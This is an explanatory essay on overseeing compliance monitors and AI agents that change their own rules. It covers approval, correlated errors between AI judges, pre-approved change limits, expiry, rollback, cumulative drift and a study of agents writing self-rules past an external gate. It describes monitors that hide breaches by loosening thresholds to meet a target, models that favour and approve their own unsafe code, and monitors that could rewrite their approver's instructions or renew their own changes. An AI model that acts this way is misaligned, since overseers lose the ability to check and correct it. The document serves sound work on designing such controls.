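Agencies that write rules usually have to publish a draft and consider objections. New York dropped its proposed ban on certain kinds of tuning from the final rule after objections to the draft. A bank's customers get no such notice when a monitor changes X, and publishing the new value would help criminals avoid it. Any check on the change therefore has to come from inside the bank or from its regulator.

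### Effective challenge

US bank regulators call a good internal check "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get a model changed. The experts need enough knowledge to find the faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing in the organisation to have something done about them. The idea appears in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2), issued with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation on 17 April 2026.

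JPMorgan's experience shows why a reviewer's standing matters. On paper, the bank separated building models from approving them by having a Model Review Group. But the OCC found in 2012 that the group could not provide effective challenge, according to the Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs. Model developers withheld documents the group had requested, and the bank was using 40 VaR models that the group had disapproved. The group had also approved the Chief Investment Office's new model while questions about it were still open.

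Under SR 26-2, the quality of a review depends on its rigour rather than on how the bank structures its risk management, so the guidance puts less weight on formal separation than the argument for it might suggest. It does recommend clear responsibilities where model developers and validators have conflicting incentives. It also accepts that an urgent need may justify using a model before validation, with closer monitoring or limits on its use.

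The guidance is not binding. Regulators will not criticize a bank for ignoring it, but they can still act if poor control of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It replaced the general guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on models used in anti-money-laundering compliance.

SR 26-2 also excludes many compliance monitors. It defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. This excludes deterministic rule-based processes with no such theory behind them, so a fixed rule that flags every cash deposit above $10,000 would not count as a model. The regulators also exclude generative and agentic AI because they consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". A statistical system that scores accounts for unusual activity would probably be covered.

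The guidance therefore leaves out both the simplest monitors and the ones most able to rewrite themselves. If an AI agent adjusts a bank's statistical scoring system, the guidance covers the scoring system but not the agent. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said the regulators planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including both excluded types.

Banks still need some controls on excluded systems, and under SR 26-2 they should use their general risk management to choose them. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* predicts that examiners will keep asking banks what their effective challenge is for AI agents. This seems likely, but banks can't find the answer in the guidance.

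### Does a monitor have any interest in cheating?

One could object that this argument treats software like a dishonest clerk. A monitor gets no bonus and isn't embarrassed by a bad quarter, so it would seem to have no reason to change the standard.

A monitor can hide breaches without having a motive to do so if it can reach its target more easily by changing the rule than by catching breaches. The bank monitor that dropped its lower bands was following a simple instruction about the share of true alerts, but it would have hidden the missed breaches just as well as a manager who wanted to hide them.

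AI models can also be biased towards their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, several since replaced by newer ones. The models rated computer code and other actions, sometimes in a fresh conversation and sometimes right after producing them. They tended to rate the same action as safer and more correct when it appeared as their own earlier output. In one setting, this bias made a model five times as likely to approve code written under hidden instructions meant to make it unsafe.

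The bias was worse for bad work, where a reviewer matters most. In a fresh conversation, a model rated working code above faulty code about 99% of the time. When it wrote and judged the code in the same reply, the rate fell to 89%. Giving the models more time to reason did not consistently help.

Simply telling a model that it had written the code made little difference, though, so the bias doesn't seem to come mainly from a model favoring work it believes is its own. A firm could avoid much of the bias by having the model review a proposed rule in a new conversation. The firm should also test the reviewer on the model's own proposals, because Khullar and colleagues found that tests using work by others can make a biased reviewer look reliable.

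### Do people have the same conflicts?

The people who write compliance rules often work toward worse targets than an automated monitor would. JPMorgan's investment unit wanted to get back under its risk limit without selling anything, and U.S. Bank capped its alerts to match the small number of investigators it had. Even a monitor with a badly chosen target might have been more consistent.

This is a good objection to the view that any human approval is safe, but a poor reason to let the monitor change the rules. Separation of duties exists because people have conflicts of interest, and it applies whether the proposer is a trader, a manager or a machine. The approver can have some biases, as long as they would not usually gain from the same bad changes as the proposer or make the same mistakes. A head of trading who approves a trader's request may fail this test even though they are two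 different people.

### Can a second AI approve the changes?

If the approver only has to be different from the monitor, it could be another AI model. A model would be cheap and fast enough to review a monitor that proposes hundreds of changes a day. The main problem is that the two models may make the same mistakes.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models both accept the same false claim. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share that both accept is

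p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose the claim is "this rule change is safe", and that the proposer and the approver would each accept 10% of bad changes. If their errors are independent, both will accept only 1% of bad changes, and the approver will catch 90% of the ones that get past the proposer. Correlated errors make the approver much less useful:

| Each model's error rate | Correlation | Bad changes both accept | Share of the proposer's mistakes that the approver catches |
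|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 1.0% | 90% |
| 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% | 67% |
| 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% | 58% |
| 5% | 0.36 | 2.0% | 61% |

The two correlations come from the study, which compared 15 models on five sets of claims. With one method of reading the models' internal signals, the average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With a second method, the share rose from 8.4% for same-family pairs to 8.9% for different-family pairs, so mixing families did not help. Using more accurate models made a bigger difference (last row of the table).

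The models judged fixed statements, many about simple facts, so the exact figures may not apply to compliance rules. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors are more correlated when one model judges another's writing, as an approver would.

They also describe a way to catch some shared mistakes without knowing the right answer. A firm could ask both models whether a change will make the monitor miss more breaches, and separately whether it will not. If both models say yes to both questions, they share an error. But if both confidently give the same wrong answer, the check will miss it, because their answers are as consistent as correct ones would be.

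Other recent work mostly supports this. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that AI judges from different providers are about as correlated as judges from the same provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), expert scientists noted that a second or third AI reviewer of a research paper often added little.

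There is some evidence on the other side. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors in astrophysics papers and found that six AI reviewing systems caught noticeably different ones, with correlations between 0.2 and 0.54. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code and documents written by an AI model. Two reviews by that same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model together found 56.7%.

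Song's result does not show that the improvement came from the difference between models, because the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model. The study is also small, and its sole author could not fully verify the records of the same-model reviews. Still, a second model may be more useful for finding faults than for giving a yes-or-no verdict.

A firm that wants an AI approver should therefore test it on bad changes that the proposing model has suggested and rated safe. A generic test might give a catch rate of 90% when the approver catches only 58% of the proposer's own mistakes. An approver that catches 58% could still do better than a tired person clicking "accept" 500 times a day, but r in the earlier formula for skipping approval should be the lower figure.

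The monitor also must not be able to edit the approver's instructions or replace the approver with a more lenient model. If it can, it can still change the rules, with one extra step. For some changes, a simpler fixed program outside the monitor's control may be a better final check. Researchers have tested this approach with AI agents.

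## Changes approved in advance and kept within limits

A fixed program can check whether a rule change stays within limits that a person has set, though it can't tell whether the change is wise. This allows a middle position between reviewing every change and reviewing none. People approve a set of possible changes, the tests each one must pass and the conditions for undoing it. The monitor can then make any change in the set by itself but needs approval for all others.

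Suppose a bank's monitor scores accounts from 0 to 100 and raises an alert at 70. The compliance officer lets the monitor move the threshold between 66 and 74. Before a new value takes effect, the monitor has to replay three months of stored cases with it, and the change fails if it would have missed more than 5% of the alerts that led to a report. If the number of alerts falls by a third in any week, a separate program resets the threshold to 70.

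The officer reads one proposal instead of hundreds, so they have time to read it properly. Changes inside the set also take effect without delay. But the review is harder, because the officer has to be willing to accept the worst change in the set. If leaving the threshold at 74 for a year would be unacceptable, the range shouldn't include 74.

For tuning, a range of numbers may be enough to describe the approved changes. Rewriting rules is much harder to approve this way, because nobody can test "any new rule that catches more fraud" in advance.

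### Price bands on US stock exchanges

US stock exchanges have used a simple version of this for more than a decade. After the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the prices of individual shares swung violently within minutes, the exchanges wrote a plan called Limit Up-Limit Down. It prevents a share from trading outside a band around its recent price. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, approved the plan as a pilot in 2012 and permanently in 2019.

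Under the formula in an SEC order in the Federal Register (2024), the middle of the band is the average price of eligible trades over the previous five minutes. The band extends 5% to either side for shares above $3 in the S&P 500 or Russell 1000, and 10% for most other shares above $3. A share in either index that has averaged $100 can trade between $95 and $105. If the average falls to $96, the band moves to between $91.20 and $100.80, and nobody has to approve the new limits.

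The exchanges can't change the 5% or the 10% on their own. They have to propose an amendment, which the SEC publishes for comment and then accepts or rejects. They also review the bands every year, and the *LULD 2025 Annual Report* found no need to recalibrate them.

The latest amendment covers overnight trading. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), dated 5 August, approved overnight price bands that the exchanges expect to start using on 6 December 2026. Each band runs from 20% below the lower of two reference prices, the official close and the last sale as of 7:45 p.m., to 20% above the higher one. A share that closed at $100 and had risen to $110 by 7:45 p.m. could trade overnight between $80 and $132.

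The daytime formula works well partly because the monitor doesn't produce its own input. Traders set the price, and missing bad trades can't make the monitor's band look better. A money-laundering monitor that recalculates its threshold from its own past alerts lacks this protection, even if a regulator has approved the formula.

The plan applies to places where people trade US-listed shares, so Firm B's insider-dealing monitor would fall outside it. A monitor would also fall outside the model if it could choose its own percentage, or decide for itself which shares belong in the 5% group. (Some funds do move between the groups twice a year, but a fixed test of trading volume decides which.)

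### Change plans for medical devices

A formula is not much help when the part that changes is a trained AI model, because nobody can write down in advance what the model will look like after retraining. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has this problem with medical software. Manufacturers normally need the agency's permission for each significant change, but in December 2022 Congress let them skip this step for changes consistent with a plan the FDA has already authorised.

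The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan describe the changes, the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely impact. The previous version, from December 2024, calls these parts the description of modifications, the modification protocol and the impact assessment.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for fractures in X-rays. In its description of modifications, the company might say that it will retrain the model on images from new brands of scanner. The protocol would give the steps for retraining and the score the new version must reach on images it has never seen. The impact assessment would weigh the benefits, such as better results on new scanners, against the risks, such as worse results on old ones, and explain how the company will reduce those risks.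 The plan can cover changes the software makes automatically as well as those that need human involvement.

Under an authorised plan, a manufacturer has to write down the pass mark before it sees the result, so it can't simply switch to an easier test if its new version fails. JPMorgan's investment unit did almost the opposite when it replaced a risk model that showed a breach. As Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, some modifications still need a new submission, including those that depart from the plan.

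This regime covers a compliance monitor only if it is part of a medical device, so a hospital's billing-fraud monitor would not qualify. A bank could still copy the three parts, but would find the protocol harder to write. A radiologist can find a missed fracture by looking at an X-ray that the software passed as normal. To get data to test against, a bank would first have to investigate a random sample of accounts that raised no alert.

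### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes a similar distinction for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Each system must go through a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, and Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the requirements or modifies its intended purpose.

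For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43(4) adds that a change is not substantial if the provider determined it in advance, at the first assessment, and included it in the technical documentation. Recital 128 of the Act describes such learning as a system "automatically adapting how functions are carried out".

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU law amending the Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, shows both passages unchanged. But Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the obligations for one main group of high-risk systems, those listed in Annex III, will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, so the rule on planned changes has no real track record yet.

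Its main weakness is that providers may be able to approve their own changes. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan, but under Article 43(2) the providers of most Annex III systems carry out their own conformity assessment, without an outside body. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, points out that providers can choose how broadly to define that first assessment. A provider could therefore write a very wide set of permitted changes and approve it too. National authorities can object later, and changes must still stay within the limits of the risk assessment, but these checks are weaker than having somebody else review the set first.

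Ordinary tuning can also be hard to classify. In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer's HR department uses the vendor's settings page to change the weights in a system that ranks job applicants and to lower the cut-off for its shortlist. Nobody has changed the code or the training data, but the risks may be different. CERRE wants official guidance on cases like this.

Many compliance monitors would fall outside these rules. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, which probably excludes a fixed rule that flags every cash deposit above $10,000. Annex III covers particular uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement, and a private firm's search for insider dealing doesn't obviously belong to any of them. Firm B could probably let an AI model retrain itself every night without these provisions applying. They might apply if the firm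 also used the model's scores to decide which traders to promote.

### Letting a monitor tighten its rules alone

Another proposal would let a monitor tighten its rules at any time but require a person to approve any change that loosens them. EU trading law already has a similar rule for algorithms. A strategy that reaches its execution limit switches off automatically, and a person must restart it.

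De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, suggest the same asymmetry for AI agents in banks. Signs of trouble can immediately reduce what an agent is allowed to do, but giving it more authority requires documented human approval, a time limit and later recertification, among other things.

The best reason for the asymmetry is that investigators notice extra alerts but not missing ones. The rule also stops a monitor from improving its own figures by dropping every case that isn't obvious. And a launderer who has learned to influence the monitor's settings would normally want them looser.

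But this reasoning is mostly about alerts, and tightening a monitor that blocks events can be very expensive. The earlier monitor checks 1,000,000 events, catches 99 of 100 breaches and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Suppose it tightens its rule to catch the last breach, and the false-positive rate rises to 1%. It would then wrongly block about 10,000 events instead of 1,000. If each wrong block costs £1,000 and each breach costs £99,000, the change adds about £9 million in wrong blocks to prevent one £99,000 breach.

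Tightening can also cause outages. CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024 added two detection rules, which counts as tightening, so a policy of this kind would have let it through without a person's approval. If a monitor blocks more traffic whenever it detects signs of an attack, an attacker can deliberately take a shop offline by faking an attack that resembles customer traffic, so that the monitor blocks the real customers.

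Approval to loosen a rule also tends to be slow, so small errors build up in one direction. Suppose the right alert threshold stays the same, but random noise in the data leads a monitor to propose a one-point change every week, half of them up and half down. The 26 decreases, which tighten the rule, take effect at once, while the 26 increases wait for a busy compliance officer to approve them. After a year the threshold has fallen from 80 to 54.

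For reasons like these, the SEC refused an October 2023 request from the exchanges to put nearly all exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds that trade like shares, in the group with narrower 5% bands. The exchanges had a reasonable case, because prices moved back within five to ten minutes after most of the trades that narrower bands would have stopped. This suggests that investors had traded at a bad price during a brief shortage of buyers or sellers.

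The SEC rejected the amendment in September 2024, according to the Federal Register. A few heavily traded funds dominated the exchanges' averages, which barely reflected nearly 2,000 funds with much less trading. Narrower bands might have interrupted trading in some of those funds when their prices were moving for good reason. A monitor allowed to narrow the bands on its own would have done so based on the averages.

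### Which direction is tighter?

The proposal also needs a definition of "tighter", and flagging more cases is not enough. Suppose the old rule flagged 1,000 stored cases and the new rule flags 1,200. A replay might show that only 900 cases appear on both lists. The change would then add 300 cases and drop 100, giving the customers in those 100 cases more freedom without anyone approving it.

Under a stricter definition, a new rule would count as tighter only if it flags everything the old one did. Lowering a single threshold passes this test, but retraining an AI model almost never will, because some scores go up and others go down. Nearly every retraining would therefore need approval. A new rule that passes the test on stored cases could also still miss future cases that the old one would have caught.

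Even a rule that passes can loosen enforcement somewhere else. Under U.S. Bank's monthly quota, giving one group of customers higher scores would have pushed others off the list. CERRE describes a similar problem with a chain of hospital systems. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another monitors patients afterwards, using looser alert thresholds for those the first rated low-risk. If the first is recalibrated within its approved plan, the second, though unchanged, may start to miss patients it would once have caught.

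Then there are changes that help one group and burden another. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues simulated 200 components that decide on loans for two groups of applicants. The groups were equally creditworthy, but one had sparse credit records, so estimates of its creditworthiness were less certain. Each component scored an applicant as

estimate − λ·s

where s is the uncertainty of the estimate (0.65 for the group with sparse records and 0.30 for the other) and λ is how much the component dislikes uncertainty. λ started at about 0.3, which cost the first group 0.195 points and the second 0.09. If λ rises to 1, the penalties become 0.65 and 0.30, so the gap between them grows from about 0.1 to 0.35.

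The components became more cautious over the simulation, and the difference in approval rates between the groups grew from 5 percentage points to 41. No component broke its own rule of treating applicants with the same score the same way. The model is stylised, so it can't show how large the effect would be at a real bank. But a lender would probably describe a rising λ as tightening, while people with short credit histories would say they were being refused loans they could repay.

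A workable version of the proposal would therefore be narrow. The monitor could lower the alert threshold on its own, because this mainly takes up reviewers' time, which a cap on extra alerts can limit. It could also tighten a block, but only with a cap on how many people the change affects. A person would review any change that misses even a few cases the old rule caught or that mainly affects one group.

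### Expiry and rollback

Automatic expiry removes much of the danger of temporary changes. If each decrease in the noisy example lasted four weeks unless a person renewed it, about two would be in force at any time, and the threshold would stay near 78 instead of falling to 54. The main advantage is that the compliance officer wouldn't have to do anything, since forgotten changes are usually ones that nobody had time to look at.

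The monitor must not be able to renew its own changes, because a one-day rule renewed every night is effectively permanent. A firm could also cap the total time a change is in force, for example by allowing a temporary block on a type of payment for at most 7 days in any 30.

An expiry date is safer for a loosened rule than for a tightened one. When a loosened rule expires, the stricter rule returns, and the worst result is usually that some staff are annoyed. But the expiry of an emergency block exposes the vulnerability it covered, and an attacker may be waiting for that date. The monitor should therefore warn a person well before a block expires, so they can decide whether to make it permanent.

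A rule described as temporary may have no expiry date. The new overnight price bands are an interim measure, which the exchanges plan to replace after studying overnight trading. But the SEC's order sets no end date, so the bands will presumably stay until the exchanges propose something better and the SEC approves it.

The AI Act has a stricter model in Article 46. In certain emergencies, police or civil protection authorities can start using a high-risk AI system without prior authorisation, as long as they request authorisation during or after the use without undue delay. If the request is refused, they must stop immediately and discard all the results. Under the same model, a compliance monitor whose rule change was refused would have to restore the old rule, lift the blocks made under the new one and delete any resulting marks against customers.

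(The Act also makes some approvals expire. Under Article 44, a certificate from an outside assessment body lasts at most four years for Annex III systems and five for systems covered by EU product-safety laws. But most Annex III providers assess themselves and have no certificate that could expire.)

Undoing a loosened rule means reviewing the cases it missed as well as restoring the old threshold. If a bank mistakenly raised its threshold for six weeks, somebody has to run the cases from those weeks through the old rule. The bank needs the data from that period and enough investigators to handle the sudden increase in alerts. The monitor should have no access to the old rule or the means of restoring it, and somebody should practise restoring it before an emergency, because an untested rollback may not work.

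### How small steps add up

Limits on each change don't limit the total. Suppose a bank reviews cash deposits above £10,000, and its monitor can raise this threshold by up to 5% at a time. Ten increases multiply it by 1.05 to the power of 10, which is about 1.63:

| Increases of 5% | Threshold | Rise since approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £10,000 | 0% |
| 1 | £10,500 | 5% |
| 2 | £11,025 | 10% |
| 5 | £12,763 | 28% |
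| 10 | £16,289 | 63% |

Every step was permitted, and a reviewer who compared each version with the one before would have seen only a 5% change. But a reviewer would have rejected the full 63% increase in a single step, or at least asked the reason for it.

The remedy is to measure the total change from the last version that a person approved. If a £10,000 threshold can rise by at most 10% in total, the monitor can raise it once by 5% and then by slightly less, to £11,000. Any rise beyond that needs a person's approval. The monitor can still lower the threshold and raise it again within the limit any number of times, so it can adapt.

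Price bands are measured from a moving point, the share's average price over the previous five minutes. If a large company's share falls steadily by 1% a minute, with trades spread evenly, its price stays about 2.5% below that average and never reaches the 5% limit, although the share loses about 45% of its value in an hour. This makes sense for price bands because the plan is meant to stop sudden jumps while letting a share's price settle at a new level. A legal obligation doesn't settle at a new level in the same way, so a compliance threshold should have a fixed starting point.

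The FDA's system also has a fixed starting point. A manufacturer can often get a new device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has changed under an authorised plan, the new one must be compared with the version from before those changes, according to the FDA's 2024 guidance. Otherwise each new device could differ a little more from anything the agency had examined.

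Limiting the effect of the changes also helps, since a 10% rise in a threshold might remove 2% of alerts or half of them. Launderers who know the £10,000 threshold will send many £10,500 deposits once those stop triggering alerts. A firm could require that the current rules still flag at least 95% of the cases that the last approved version would have flagged. This limit has to apply to the combined effect of all changes, because ten changes that each drop 5% of the remaining cases would remove about 40% of the original cases.

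One limit should cover the combined effect of changes to all the settings. If a monitor raises its threshold, shortens the period it looks back over and widens an exception, each change might cause it to miss 10% of the cases it would otherwise catch. If these losses are independent, the monitor would miss about 27% in total, even though each setting is within its own limit.

Repeated approvals can still get around this. If a busy officer clicks "approve" after every 5% increase, each click creates a new starting point, and ten clicks produce the same 63% increase. The approval screen should therefore also show the total change since the first thoroughly tested version.

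CERRE suggests a similar safeguard for the AI Act, with periodic checks on whether small updates have together become a substantial modification. It adds that regulators should weigh this against the extra work for companies. Checking a threshold seems to take little work, since it means comparing two numbers. Checking a retrained model would take more, because the firm has to keep the approved version working and run the same cases through both.

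### A 2026 design for banks

A September 2026 paper by De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues at Santander's AI lab combines many of these ideas in a design called ARIA. The paper covers banks whose AI agents work on credit, fraud and compliance.

ARIA's process for changing policy starts with evidence that something is wrong, such as an incident, a near miss, a regulator's comment or a successful attack by a team of test agents. Staff turn this into a proposed amendment and register it before testing, so nobody can quietly change the aim afterwards. They then test versions of it away from live customers, for example by replaying old cases. The amendment takes effect only if evidence supports it, the policy's owner approves it, it passes regression checks (tests that it hasn't broken anything that used to work) and there is a plan for rolling it back.

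Suppose agents at a bank keep approving payments to newly created companies that turn out to be fraudulent. A proposed amendment might hold every first payment to a company less than 30 days old. In a replay, the amendment stops most of the fraud, but in a regression check it also holds the first wages paid by many genuine start-ups. The owner might then approve a version that exempts payroll, with instructions for removing it if complaints rise.

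This design is more cautious than the middle position because the owner approves each policy amendment. The system can act alone only to restrict an agent, by reducing the agent's authority, isolating it or shutting it down. The design also separates duties, so that business staff who own the policy run the process, a risk committee is accountable for it, and internal audit only audits.

ARIA is a design whose benefits are untested. The paper says it is not evidence that Santander uses such a system. Its two simulations concern unequal lending and early warning of changes in behaviour, so neither tests the process for changing policy. In the lending simulation, automatic restrictions held the gap in approval rates between groups at about 5 percentage points. But the simulated controls measured the gap perfectly and acted on it without delay, whereas a real bank may not know which group an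 applicant belongs to.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues expect drawbacks as well, including agents restricted by mistake, slower service and lost business. They propose a trial comparing banks' fixed policies, policies that change only after incidents, and ARIA's process. It would measure how often an amendment breaks something that used to work, how long owners take to approve one and how complicated the rules become. Complexity matters because a bank that adds a rule after every incident may end up with a policy that fits last year's frauds and that no owner can read. They acknowledge that a bank testing its own design has a reason to find that it works, and they want outside researchers who are free to publish bad results.

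## What happens when AI agents write their own rules

ARIA leaves each amendment to a human owner, and nobody has tested its process for changing policy. There is better evidence on a more automated system, in which an AI agent writes its own rules and a separate program selects which to keep. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) built such a system, the Harness, and tested it on agents doing everyday digital work, command-line jobs and customer service. Many of the rules that fixed one problem damaged something that already worked.

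### How the external gate works

After each turn of the agent's work, an automatic evaluator that relies mostly on AI judges scores the turn from 0 to 1 on measures such as progress on the task. A low score alone doesn't count as a failure, because an agent halfway through a long task hasn't finished anything. The Harness reacts only if a score goes ten turns without improving and has never reached 0.5, or if it falls more than 0.15 below its best value. It then posts a notice for the agent. If the latest turn also contained a specific error, such as a wrong tool call, the Harness stores the session as a failure. The agent can read the notice, look at what went wrong and write a new rule for itself.

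An external gate then decides whether the rule will last. It replays up to three stored failures of the kind that prompted the rule, and up to two "protected" cases, which are stored sessions where the agent did well on at least one measure. If Δ is the score with the new rule minus the original score, the gate accepts the rule only if

- Δ ≥ 0.05 on the target measure in at least one failure case, and
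- Δ > −0.05 on every measure in every replayed case.

Suppose an agent deletes the wrong file and writes itself a rule to check a file's location before deleting anything. In the replay, its score on the failed task rises from 0.40 to 0.70. If its score on an old folder-tidying task falls from 0.90 to 0.84, the gate rejects the rule, even though the gain is five times the loss. If that score falls only to 0.86, the gate accepts the rule.

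The agent can't edit the gate, the evaluator, the stored cases or the record of accepted rules, which is a form of separation of duties. But a new rule takes effect while the gate is still testing it, so the agent can change its rules temporarily, though only the gate can make a change permanent.

When replay is impossible or inconclusive, the gate checks the next three sessions and keeps the rule if the original failure stops or becomes at least 5 percentage points less common. This forward trial is much weaker than replay. It includes no protected cases, so it can't detect damage elsewhere. If there is no earlier record, the gate also treats the earlier failure rate as 100%, so a rule can pass even if the failure happens again in two of the three sessions.

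### What the gate rejected

Tayebati and colleagues used three families of benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. In AppWorld, agents do long tasks in simulated everyday apps. In Terminal-Bench, they work from a command line, and in τ²-bench, they deal with customers of an airline and a retailer. Together these made four sets with 342 tasks. Four models attempted each task four times with the Harness and four times without it, which gave 16 matched pairs of runs. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

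The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate accepted 54% of them:

| Benchmark | Rules proposed | Rules accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 594 | 230 | 39% |
| τ²-bench | 1,642 | 944 | 57% |
| Terminal-Bench | 70 | 70 | 100% |

On Terminal-Bench, the gate accepted all 70 rules the agents proposed, which is probably a bad sign. Replaying a case there would have meant rebuilding the whole test environment, so every rule went through the forward trial instead. The gate rejected almost half the proposals elsewhere, so it's more likely that the trial was too easy to pass than that all 70 rules were good.

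The gate rejected 383 proposals because of their replay results. Of these, 211 (55%) fixed the failure that prompted them but made something else worse, in one case cutting a task-completion score by 0.60. The other 172 didn't fix the failure that prompted them.

The 55% is a share of those rejections, not of all proposals. The gate also accepted 420 rules after replay, so the 211 were about 26% of the rules that replay decided and 9% of everything the agents proposed. But a gate that checked only whether a rule fixed its own failure would have accepted all 211, and a third of the rules it accepted after replay would have been rules that had visibly done damage.

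The real number of harmful proposals could be higher, because two protected cases are a small sample. If a rule harms 10% of the agent's ordinary work, two random cases will include a harmed one only 19% of the time (1 − 0.9²). The gate would need 22 cases for a 90% chance of including one. It also doesn't pick the protected cases most likely to reveal a problem. Tayebati and colleagues list picking cases that way as an important variant to test.

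But some of the 211 may have been harmless. The gate compares each replay with the original score, and an agent's performance varies between runs. The gate picks failure cases because they scored badly and protected measures because they scored well. On a second attempt, the bad scores will tend to rise and the good ones to fall, even if the new rule does nothing. This would produce rejections that look like the 211. Replaying each case with and without the new rule would remove most of this effect. Tayebati and colleagues acknowledge that chance can affect close decisions, but they did not measure how often a repeated replay would give the same verdict.

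A rule with no effect can still fail the gate by chance. Suppose the gate replays five cases and scores four measures in each, and each score has a 2% chance of dropping by 0.05 by luck. If the scores vary independently, the gate will reject a harmless rule about a third of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰). That may be acceptable when a bad rule would do serious harm, but it makes the rejection rate a poor measure of how dangerous the agent's proposals are.

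The weaker test also seems to have decided most of the accepted rules. By the paper's account, forward trials settled every proposal that replay did not, which would include 824 of the 1,244 acceptances, or about two-thirds. (The paper's separate count of validation events gives replay a much larger role outside Terminal-Bench, so the true share may be lower.)

### Did the rules help?

Average task scores were higher with the Harness in all 16 pairs. The scores came from the benchmarks' own graders, which played no part in the gate, so the agents couldn't have raised them just by learning to satisfy the gate. Most gains were small, with a median of about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

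Only two of the 16 confidence intervals excluded zero. On AppWorld, Terra's average score rose from 0.701 to 0.723, and on the retail tasks Sonnet 5's rose from 0.669 to 0.701. All 16 pairs favoured the Harness, which would happen by luck about once in 65,536 times if the Harness had no effect and the pairs were independent. They aren't really independent, since the four models worked on the same tasks, but the consistent direction is more convincing than most of the individual results.

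This doesn't show that the gate was responsible. The study compared agents that had the whole Harness with agents that had none of it, so an agent that kept every rule it wrote might have done just as well. Tayebati and colleagues say the main missing comparison is with such an agent. They expect an agent without the gate to collect rules faster and do more damage to things that worked. But it would also meet different failures and write different rules, so nobody can work out the answer from the existing runs.

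In one run, the Harness went from helping to doing harm, even though each rule had passed the gate individually. When Luna worked on AppWorld, the Harness's average effect fell from +0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks to −0.016 in the last, while the average number of rules in force grew from 13 to 70. The agent may have had too much to read, or some rules may have contradicted others, but the data can't separate these explanations. A growing rulebook doesn't always cause a decline, since the Harness kept helping Terra on the same tasks as its rulebook grew from 10 rules to 47.

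To guard against this problem, the Harness replays all its stored cases under the current rules and checks whether any score has dropped by 0.05 or more since the case was recorded. Comparing each case with its original score should keep small losses from adding up unnoticed. The safeguard didn't prevent Luna's decline, probably because the store contains only sessions in which the Harness had found a failure, and a small loss spread over many tasks may never lower any single score by 0.05. Tracking the average score on ordinary tasks would be more likely to catch such a decline. The study also had no limit on the number of rules, and adding one might have helped if clutter was the cause.

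The evaluator made mistakes too. While Tayebati and colleagues were developing the AppWorld test, the AI judges marked agents down for using the Harness's own tools, for example to read a notice. In a sample of the judges' explanations, 14% blamed the agent for this, and 31 scores were undeserved zeros. The researchers noticed the fault and gave the judges new instructions, which cut the share to 0.17% in a sample of 4,800, with one undeserved zero. All the main results use the corrected version. An automatic gate shifts some of the work of approving rules to designing the evaluator, which people still had to do.

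All this checking raised the total cost of the runs from $177 to $304, of which $93 went on repairs. The agents also took longer, mainly because they had to wait for the evaluator after every turn. The paper gives an increase of roughly 1.7 to 7 times, but its figures show Luna's retail tasks going from 20 seconds per attempt to 175, nearly nine times as long. This would be a serious problem for an agent serving a customer, but a gate that takes a few minutes would still be a large improvement for a bank that now waits a day for a compliance officer to approve a rule.

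### Applying this to compliance monitors

The rules in this study told agents how to do their own tasks, so applying the results to compliance monitors is an inference. The main finding seems likely to carry over, because a monitor's rules also overlap. Suppose a bank's monitor keeps flagging a charity that sends money abroad every month, and proposes to ignore all regular monthly transfers. The change would fix the false positives, but the monitor would also stop flagging a confirmed fraud from last year that used regular monthly transfers. A gate that replays the old fraud would reject the change, while one that tests only the charity's transfers would accept it.

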